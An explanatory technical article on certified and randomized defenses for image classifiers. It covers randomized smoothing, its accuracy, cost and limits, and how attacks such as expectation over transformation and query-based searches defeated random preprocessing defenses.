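A hundred times as much computation raises the limit on the certified radius by only 55%. The limit applies even to a classifier that returns "cat" for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

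Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Accuracy under a particular attack can overstate true robustness, but certified accuracy cannot, apart from the small chance α of a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, and 12% at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize, so the three classifiers' accuracy without any attack fell from 67% to 57% to 44%. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

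### Making the base classifier cope with noise

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is only useful if f recognizes noisy pictures, and ordinary networks do not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 gave 8.4% accuracy even at radius zero, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Training with noise raised accuracy to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet. Training noise is therefore close to a practical requirement for standard smoothing.

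*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed the need to retrain the classifier. It places a denoiser D, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier h. The base classifier becomes f(x) = h(D(x)), and the certificate needs no new proof because the theorem holds for any f. The method works without a copy of h, so engineers could certify the predictions of commercial image-recognition services, which only let customers submit pictures and read the answers. But the first denoisers were not good enough for the method to match classifiers trained on noise, especially when engineers could not look inside h while training D.

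Diffusion models closed the gap, because these image generators are already trained to remove noise gradually added to pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a pretrained one unchanged. The engineer picks the step of the model's process at which the ratio of noise to picture matches σ, rescales the noisy picture accordingly and has the model estimate the clean picture in a single pass. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that running through many small steps is slower and lets errors build up until the result differs from the original. Combined with an ordinary classifier, the single-pass denoiser beat every earlier certified defense for ℓ2 radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Other defenses that clean pictures with diffusion models but skip the vote have no certificate.

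### Current accuracy and cost

Choosing σ is hard because one value has to work for every picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary from picture to picture. Simply picking the best σ for each picture would break the proof, which compares two clouds of noise with the same spread, because an attacker's small change might switch the system to a different σ. The method therefore smooths the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which the selection cannot change. A second classifies the picture using that σ and certifies its own radius. The smaller radius holds for the whole system, and the two error probabilities are added together. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

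The table shows their certified accuracies on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture and α = 0.001. All three rows use a diffusion denoiser. The fixed-σ rows use an off-the-shelf classifier, while Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier in the last row for their method.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
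| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ = 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero comes from the sampling limit, since 10,000 copies with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.60. At every radius in the table, one of the fixed settings does better than the flexible system, but the flexible system can be used without deciding in advance which radius matters. Flexibility helps more at large radii on CIFAR-10, where the flexible system certifies 6.7% of pictures at radius 2.0 and fixed noise with σ = 1.0 certifies 4.9%. At radius 0.5 on the same pictures, the flexible system certifies 45.3%, compared with 57.0% for fixed noise with σ = 0.25 and 49.5% with σ = 0.5. The flexible system took 22.6 seconds per picture on one recent graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

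At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy has risen from 49% in 2019 to 64.4%, and at radius 1.0 from 37% to 52.4%. The certification formula has not changed. The gains come from much larger and better networks, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Because the proof does not depend on the network's internals, it applies to better networks as soon as they are available.

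Lin and colleagues tried to remove most of the computation with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which runs the network once on the clean picture and approximates it nearby by a linear function. The method uses this approximation to estimate how noise would spread the class scores, then samples from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate instead of running the network thousands of times. For σ = 0.5, certification took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the time for one small network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. They also report far higher certified accuracies, 81.1% on CIFAR-10 and 58.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

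These accuracies are not comparable with the others because the lower bound in step 3 now applies to the fitted distribution, not to the network's actual votes on noisy pictures. Lin and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution is close to the one it replaces when the scores vary little, but the radius does not account for the remaining error. Noise with σ = 0.5 is also much larger than the small disturbance that a linear approximation requires. Lin and colleagues report 85.4% accuracy at radius zero for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, but when they counted real votes for such a network, smoothing scored 8.4%. The method may still be a useful quick estimate of robustness, but it does not provide smoothing's guarantee.

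A sounder method in the same comparison still runs the network on real noisy copies but saves time by using them more efficiently, through better confidence bounds. It took 1.2 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 instead of 9.8, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 40.9%, almost the same as standard smoothing's 41.4%.

Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, calibrate a faster check against full smoothing on a set of sample pictures. On ImageNet at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, full smoothing took 2,000 runs of the network per picture and certified 70.1% of the predictions. The faster check took 51 runs, nearly all to choose the class, and approved 56.1%. On average over many future inputs, it will approve at most 5% whose prediction an attacker has flipped, but it guarantees nothing about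 any single picture. The paper also cites a method that uses the network's weights to give a full guarantee after one run. It reached 35.0% certified accuracy at that radius with a somewhat different network, compared with 56.1% for smoothing.

### Poisoned training data

The same argument can cover attackers who tamper with the training examples if f stands for the whole process of training a network and then classifying a picture with it. The input to f is then the training set together with the picture, and the noise consists of random changes to both. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied this idea to attackers who change training labels. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each network on a small random sample of the data, optionally with noise on the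 pictures and labels, and let the networks vote. Most samples contain few or no poisoned examples, so the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy training sets only slightly and cannot overturn a clear majority. Rose and Oprea tested this on handwritten ones and sevens, with an attacker who could alter 2% of the training pictures and the test picture, each by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. They certified more than 45% of predictions, while an earlier method that added noise to the full training set certified none. This takes far more computation than smoothing over a single picture, because each vote requires a newly trained network, and they trained 10,000 of them for the handwritten digits. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines noise in training with noise at test time by using differential privacy, where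 the method originated. It describes each source of noise by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible τ for every K, and merges the profiles into one certificate with existing numerical tools from privacy research.

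## Where does the smoothing guarantee stop?

The theorem behind randomized smoothing is sound but narrow. It covers only changes of limited size, measured in one particular way, and it assumes exact arithmetic and truly random draws. A certificate means that a prediction stays the same under those changes, but the prediction can still be wrong. Only some of these limits have good remedies.

### Larger radii at the expense of some classes

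More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) measured both effects on CIFAR-10, using the same σ for training and smoothing. In the results below, the average radius over all pictures counts a wrong prediction as zero.

| Noise σ | Average radius, correct predictions | Average radius, all pictures | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class |
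|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

Raising σ above 0.5 increases the certified radii, but the extra errors cancel out the gain. The errors are also uneven across classes. In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.0.

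Mohapatra and colleagues trace this imbalance to the shape of the region that the base classifier f assigns to each class. Suppose the input is a single number, and f returns "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" everywhere else. For an input at 1, half the noisy copies fall above 1 and a few more fall below −1, so "cat" loses the vote and its region shrinks. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns "cat" only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, the region is about half its original width. Above σ = 1.48 it vanishes, because more than half the noisy copies of even the midpoint fall outside the original region.

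In a picture with thousands of values, much less noise can make an enclosed region vanish. Noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture typically lie about 55σ from the original, so a ball-shaped region with a radius of 10 would disappear at about σ = 0.18. Real regions are not balls, and smoothing would hardly work if they were. But classes with more enclosed regions still lose part of them to neighboring classes.

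Training with noise helps, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that it does not always solve the problem. Such training optimizes f to label individual noisy copies correctly, which differs from winning the vote on every picture. They construct a two-class dataset on which the best noise-trained classifier, once smoothed, is almost always right about one class and almost always wrong about the other. With the data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the effect appears at a σ of about 0.7, well within the range researchers use.

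Better networks and diffusion denoisers have since raised average accuracy. A smoothed classifier with high average accuracy can still misclassify nearly every example of one class, so users should check its accuracy for each class.

### Small changes to every pixel

Researchers often test defenses against an attacker who can change every value in a picture by up to a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ budget). Changing d values by e each gives an ℓ2 distance of e√d. A guarantee with ℓ2 radius R therefore covers such changes only up to e = R/√d.

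A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is that amount times the square root of 150,528, which is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore allows each value to change by only 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step out of 255. Covering the common limit of eight steps per value would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

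Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that no kind of noise can do much better than Gaussian noise for the ℓ∞ norm on large images.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise added independently to each value in a picture. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all d values and compares the total with a cutoff. If the noise on each value has standard deviation σ, it partly cancels out in the total, which varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by e raises the total by ed, so the attack changes the total much more than the noise does once e is well above σ/√d.

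Under their bound, if f returns one class for 99% of noisy copies and another for 1%, no independent noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves 2.33σ/√d. For a 224×224-pixel image and σ = 0.5, switching to another noise distribution could raise the guarantee from 0.8 brightness steps to at most 2.3.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) also allowed noise that is correlated between pixels. They proved that to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Brightness has a fixed range, so in large enough images the noise hides the content. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is close to the best smoothing can do.

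In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) went further by letting the noise depend on the picture. They required only that very different pictures remain distinguishable after smoothing, and the certifiable ℓ∞ radius still shrank as 1/√d. This result describes how the radius scales with d but leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not determine what radius is possible for a picture of a given size.

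Choosing the noise carefully does help with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values. Yang and colleagues certified 25% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ1 radius of 4 using noise drawn evenly from a fixed interval, compared with 14% for the best earlier method. A training method that encourages stable predictions raised their figure to 39%.

The impossibility results apply to methods that use only f's vote shares. Yang and colleagues point to an existing method that avoids the limit by gathering more statistics about f, but it is 100 times slower.

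Another option is to reduce d. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smoothed language models that detect attacks in network traffic. An attacker can choose the destination port and packet sizes, but not how the other computer responds. Li therefore added noise only to the features an attacker can set directly, 14 to 27 of them depending on the dataset. With 14 features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.19. At the radius needed for this budget, Li reports certified accuracies of 55–100% on two datasets. On a third dataset, the standard training recipe failed, and certified accuracy became useful only after training with more noisy copies. The guarantee does not cover features that an attacker can influence indirectly, such as the overall rate of traffic. This approach rarely works for photographs, because an attacker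 who can edit the file can alter every pixel.

### A small chance of error and a large bill

Smoothing estimates vote shares from samples, so a certificate can be false. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) says that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%. It adds that even this rate is unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, and that reducing it takes significantly more samples.

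The warning seems overstated for pictures on which all n copies agree. The lower bound on the vote share is then α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error, so reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 at the same radius takes exactly twice as many copies. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A system that certifies a million pictures a day might well need α = 0.000001, since at α = 0.001 it could issue up to a thousand false certificates a day on average.

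Computation is the larger problem. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per picture, and that most researchers have therefore tested it on at most 1,000 pictures. With 1,000 pictures, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between methods may be chance.

LipNeXt certifies predictions without noise. It relies on a Lipschitz bound K, which means that if two inputs are a distance r apart, their outputs differ by at most Kr. If a two-class network chooses a class by the sign of its score, a score of s guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of |s|/K. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so a network has K = 1 if none of its layers stretches distances. Hu and colleagues build the layers from rotations and reflections, which preserve distances, and from operations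 that shift features to neighboring positions or take absolute values.

Earlier networks of this kind were usually small, partly because it took a lot of computation to keep the weight matrices from stretching their inputs during training. Hu and colleagues found a way to update the matrices with less computation and scaled to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 14.2% to 22.4%. The table compares their largest network with smoothing at σ = 0.5. The smoothing results come from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who used a standard 50-layer network, and Sun and colleagues, who used a diffusion denoiser.

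| Method | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 1.0 | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | 1 |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1.0 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothing, 50-layer network | 60.0% | 56.1% | – | 2,000 |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | 74.4% | – | 52.4% | 10,000 |

Smoothing is clearly ahead on ImageNet, especially at the larger radius, but the two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. The best LipNeXt network certified 81.7% of pictures at radius 0.14. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) certified 84.8% at radius 0.10 and 77.8% at 0.25 with standard smoothing and σ = 0.12, though on only 500 pictures. For small pictures and small radii, an engineer may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing the deterministic method. However, that method requires a specially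 built network, whereas smoothing can work with an existing one.

The faster check from Zargarbashi and colleagues keeps ordinary networks but weakens the guarantee. They run full smoothing on a few hundred unlabeled pictures, then set a confidence threshold high enough that pictures without a certificate rarely pass. An engineer can also run full smoothing on the pictures that fail the check. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, that option averaged 829 network runs per picture instead of 2,000.

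The savings shrink at larger radii. At radius 0.5, the faster check alone approved 29.0% of predictions, while full smoothing certified 54.7%. The 5% limit on false approvals holds only on average over pictures like those used to set the threshold, so the rate can be higher for a rare class. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit could favor those where false approvals are more common. If the incoming pictures change, the threshold has to be set again. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to compute a full certificate.

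### Rounding errors and bad random numbers

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein showed how much this can matter with a one-line classifier. It takes a number x, subtracts a constant a, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it always returns class 1, but on a computer, rounding sometimes changes the result slightly and it returns class 0.

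With a set to 210/255, or about 0.82, and the classifier smoothed with σ = 0.5, practically all noisy copies of a passed the test, because the computer had produced them by adding noise to a. Only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed. The usual procedure certified class 1 within a radius of 1.9 around a, or 1.26 with a cruder statistical bound. Yet the smoothed classifier returned class 0 for the input 0, which is only 0.82 away.

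The theorem fails here because it relies on nearby inputs producing mostly the same noisy copies. Rounding leaves faint traces of the original input in each copy, and these add up over thousands of pixel values. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, Voráček and Hein could find another that differed by at most two brightness steps per value and shared almost no noisy copies with it. The chance that a copy of one could also be a copy of the other was at most about two in ten million.

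They used this to design a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, grouped into two classes. Smoothing certified 100% accuracy at radius 3, although every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they tested. They worry that a company that knows the test pictures could fake its certificates, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

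Voráček and Hein offer a simple repair for pictures. They round every noisy value to a whole brightness step and use random integers to draw the rounded values directly from a table of exact probabilities, so no trace of the original rounding remains. In the one-line example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct. For ordinary networks, certified accuracy hardly changed. The time per CIFAR-10 picture rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds because the same noise was reused for all pictures, but this means one unlucky set of draws can affect many certificates at once. With fresh noise for each picture, the time was 31.7 seconds.

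Deterministic certificates have rounding problems too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples just inside certified radii. They moved from the input toward the nearest decision boundary, stopped at the certified distance and tried many inputs that differed only in their last digits. They found adversarial examples for up to 23% of handwritten digits with a linear classifier and up to 15% with a neural network certified by a leading verifier. They succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the size of the change. Many of these violations are tiny, so they weaken the proof more than the system's security. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues instead compute upper and lower limits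 for every intermediate result, so that the final radius is never too large.

Smoothing also depends on its source of randomness. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) show in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that an attacker who tampers with the random number generator can undermine the certificates by covertly changing the distribution of the noise. The altered generator still passed NIST's randomness tests at their default settings, so passing those tests does not show that a generator is safe for smoothing. Voráček and Hein's repair does not help, because it assumes a fair coin, so engineers have to protect the generator as carefully as the network.

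The theorem also requires the base classifier f to treat each noisy copy independently, although f may be random. This condition is easy to overlook when f is someone else's online service. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. The program would receive excellent certificates during those first calls, but its answers would then change.

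### Stable predictions can be wrong

Even a flawless certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet tests with the 50-layer network, one in five predictions that full smoothing certified at radius 0.14 was wrong. With a newer network behind a diffusion denoiser, three in ten of those certified at radius 0.25 were wrong. Researchers can tell which certified predictions are wrong because they have the correct labels, but a user usually can't.

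Certified radii are also tiny compared with most everyday changes. Brightening a 224×224 color picture by ten steps out of 255, which a person might barely notice, moves it an ℓ2 distance of 15.2, about 30 times a certified radius of 0.5. Fog, a different camera or a slight change of angle can easily move a picture as far. The noise training that smoothing normally requires may even make a model less robust to some of these changes, since it nearly tripled the error rate on fog in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

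The smoothing procedure works as usual on an unfamiliar picture and can produce a valid certificate. If a tumor detector misreads a slide from a new hospital because the laboratory uses a different stain, a certificate for that slide guarantees that the detector will misread nearly identical slides in the same way.

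## Does random processing of inputs stop an attacker who knows about it?

Randomized smoothing runs a network thousands of times to obtain its guarantee. A defense that needs far less computation alters each input at random, runs the network once and returns the answer. It provides no proof of robustness, so the only evidence for it is how well it survives attacks. Attackers with access to the weights have broken most of these defenses. Randomness does hinder attackers who can only send queries, though often less than the first tests suggested.

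### Why the early defenses looked strong

In 2018, the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted papers on three defenses of this kind. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each picture. In their hardest test, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had got right before the attack. Stochastic activation pruning, like dropout applied at run time, sets a random selection of activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. The third defense transforms the picture before classification. Its strongest versions delete random pixels and fill in the gaps, or rebuild the picture from small patches of clean photographs. These versions kept accuracy above 60% under attack, and their developers called the attacker's ignorance of the random draws "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses".

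Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that all three results came from weak attacks. The attack on resizing had fitted its changes to a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and those changes failed on other patterns. The attack on pruning took only one gradient step. PGD follows the signs of the gradient, which a single random draw estimates poorly.

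For example, suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss at an average rate of 1, but the rate varies between draws along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from one draw then has the right sign only 63% of the time. The average of 10 draws has the right sign 85% of the time, and the average of 100 draws almost always does, because the noise obscures the weakness in a single gradient without removing it.

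Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient, meaning that the defense's design denies the attacker a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Randomness can cause this, as can operations with no usable derivative. Of nine unproven defenses at the conference that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

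### Averaging over the noise

Their remedy for randomness was expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of attacking one random version of the system, the attacker increases the average loss over all versions. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ₓ E[L(θ, t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(θ, t(x), y)],

because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates the right-hand side from m draws t₁, …, tₘ, so each round of PGD becomes

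xⁱ⁺¹ = Π(xⁱ + α·sign((1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, tⱼ(xⁱ), y))).

As before, α is the step size and Π pulls the picture back within the budget. The attacker only needs to know the distribution of the random draws and doesn't have to predict the next one. A modest random sample of the picture's possible versions at each step is enough, because a change that raises the average loss on the sample tends to work on versions outside it too. This answers Xie and colleagues' argument that nobody could attack all 12,528 versions of a picture at once.

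EOT reduced the accuracy of the resizing defense from 32.8% to 0.0% with a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered picture ten times out of ten, so one lucky random draw was not enough. Averaging 10 gradients per step reduced the accuracy of activation pruning to 0%, or to below 10% under the same strict rule. Accuracy also fell to 0% for the strongest of the picture transformations. Some of these transformations have no usable derivative, so the attack applied them normally but computed the gradient as if they left the picture unchanged.

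Many researchers concluded that random defenses at least force attackers to use EOT. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by repeating published attacks on five defenses with only one random draw per step. The table shows how many gradients each attack computed per picture.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
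|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Later defense A | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Later defense B | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The ordinary attack worked against resizing and pruning without any other adjustment. It needed smaller steps against the random transformations, and smaller and more numerous steps against the two later defenses. Small steps average out the randomness by themselves. In the pixel example, a hundred steps that each have a 63% chance of going the right way produce a net movement of about 26 steps in that direction.

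EOT does help when there is more noise. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks smoothed with σ = 0.5, trying to make them predict a particular wrong class. Using 1,000 gradients per picture, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures when it took 100 steps and averaged 10 draws at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. But none of the five defenses in the table had enough randomness to stop an attacker who ignored the randomness and took enough steps.

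### Robustness that comes from errors

A designer could respond by adding more randomness, but the network must then be trained to cope with it, or it will make too many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, and they illustrate the problem with two bell curves.

Each input is a single number x, which has mean 1 in class +1 and mean −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5 toward the wrong class.

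1. **No defense.** The classifier is right for a share Φ(1) = 0.841 of inputs before the attack and Φ(0.5) = 0.691 after it, where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Among inputs that it classified correctly at first, 0.691/0.841 = 0.82 survive.
2. **Noise added.** The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. The mean is not zero because real transformations also tend to shift the input. The classes now center on 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of √2. Accuracy is ½[Φ(2/√2) + Φ(0)] = 0.711 before the attack and ½[Φ(1.5/√2) + Φ(−0.5/√2)] = 0.609 after it, so the surviving share is 0.86.
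3. **Retrained.** The classifier learns to subtract the shift of 1. Accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 before the attack and Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638 after it, and the surviving share is 0.84.
4. **Majority vote.** The system takes a vote over noisy copies of x, as in smoothing. With enough copies, the result is the sign of x again, so every figure returns to its starting value.

| Version | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
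|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Noise added | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Retrained | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Noise lowers accuracy under attack over all inputs from 0.69 to 0.61, even though the surviving share in the last column rises. The share rises because noise already causes errors on many of the inputs that an attack would have flipped, and the last column leaves those inputs out. Part of the rise does not depend on randomness, since always adding exactly 1 would raise the surviving share to 0.84 while lowering accuracy under attack to 0.62.

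When ε is greater than 1, the retrained noisy classifier is more accurate under attack than the undefended one, but both are right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Gao and colleagues generalize the pattern in a theorem. In the two-curve setting, the robustness that a defense provides, measured by the surviving share, strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant to the defense. A classifier F is perfectly invariant if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every transformation t that the defense might draw. The defense then never changes an answer, so it cannot protect anything. Accuracy over all inputs, by contrast, rises with invariance in the example, from 0.61 to 0.64 to 0.69. The fully invariant system is no better than the undefended one on either measure.

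The theorem covers only this simple setting, but experiments with photographs followed the same pattern. The BaRT defense, which had withstood attacks for three years, applies several transformations in a row, chosen at random from a set of 25. Gao and colleagues tested it with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training the network on transformed pictures raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but it also raised the success rate of attacks to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise gave a similar result. With σ of 0.3 or more, pushing a network toward a chosen wrong class was almost impossible if the network had not been trained on the noise, and much easier if it had.

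They suggest that future defenses should use randomness that disturbs the attack but not the answers on ordinary pictures. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attempt something like this in *DRIFT*. They argue that EOT works because the gradients from different random versions of a system mostly point the same way, and they train four small filters to make those gradients disagree. The filters sit in front of an unchanged network, and training also rewards them for preserving the correct label.

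Under EOT attacks with a budget of 4/255, four ImageNet networks with these filters kept 48–57% accuracy, while BaRT kept 0–11% under attacks that also approximated its missing derivatives. Without the terms that make gradients disagree, one of the networks kept 3.7% accuracy instead of 53.8%, so choosing filters at random was not enough by itself. But the attacks ran for only 40 steps, while Gao and colleagues used 200 to 40,000. An attacker who knows the four filters can also average over them without sampling error. Earlier defenses did worse once other researchers attacked them, so these accuracies are best read as upper limits.

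### Attackers who can only send queries

A black-box attacker who sees a score for each class can guide the search with the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

One type of attack estimates the gradient. If J(x) is the margin, the attacker picks a random direction u and a small distance μ and computes

[J(x + μu) − J(x)]/μ · u.

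The attacker can approximate the gradient by comparing the margins from pairs of queries in many directions and averaging the results. Noise increases the number of queries this takes. Suppose the true difference between two margins is 0.01 and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reported margin. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times the signal. The attacker has to repeat the pair of queries 200 times to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and 800 times to reduce it to half that size.

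Random search is harder to disrupt. The Square attack changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that lowers the margin. It depends only on whether a change helped, not on how much, and it can recover from some wrong decisions.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares several random defenses against both types of attack. The paper's own defense multiplies all the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, by one random positive number m. This changes the ratio of any two probabilities from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)ᵐ. With two classes at 60% and 40%, m = 0.5 gives 55% and 45%, while m = 10 gives 98% and 2%. The top class stays the same, so the defense doesn't reduce accuracy, but it does make the reported confidence less trustworthy. When m ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, the average gap between confidence and actual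 accuracy rose from 2.7 percentage points to 4.5.

The Square attack made an undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify every picture, after 115 queries on average. The table shows the attack's success against four defenses when the attacker sends each picture once and when the attacker repeats each query and averages the scores.

| Defense | Accuracy lost | 1 query | 10 queries | 25 queries | 100 queries |
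|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 3.4 points | 57% | 74% | 95% | 85% |
| Noise on the activations | 0.6 points | 59% | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 points | 57% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Random scaling, m up to 1,000 | none | 36% | 43% | 76% | 73% |

Averaging clearly works, even against random scaling. Success probably stops rising after 25 repetitions because the attacker had 10,000 queries in total, so using 100 per step leaves only 100 steps. With 25 repetitions, successful attacks on random scaling took 889 queries on average, about eight times as many as without a defense. For an attacker who did not repeat queries, doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised success against Dashtbani and colleagues' defense by only about two points. They take this as a sign of genuine robustness, but the test did not cover averaging, and they acknowledge that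 an attacker with enough repeated observations could remove the effect of the randomness altogether.

There may be an easier way around random scaling than averaging. In the defense's threat model, the attacker sees the scaled logits of all the classes, and m cancels out of any ratio of gaps between them. For example, logits of 5, 4 and 1 have gaps of 1 and 4 below the top score, a ratio of 0.25. With m = 10 they become 50, 40 and 10, and the ratio is still 0.25. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so the attacker can lower it instead of the margin and measure it without averaging. The adaptive tests of the defense covered only averaging.

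### Deterministic defenses against queries

Some designers now prefer to distort the scores without randomness. An early example reverses the slope of the reported margin, so changes that help the attack appear to hinder it. An attacker can counter this by searching in the opposite direction whenever progress stops. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found that this reduced the accuracy of one defended ImageNet network from 79.9% to 17.5%.

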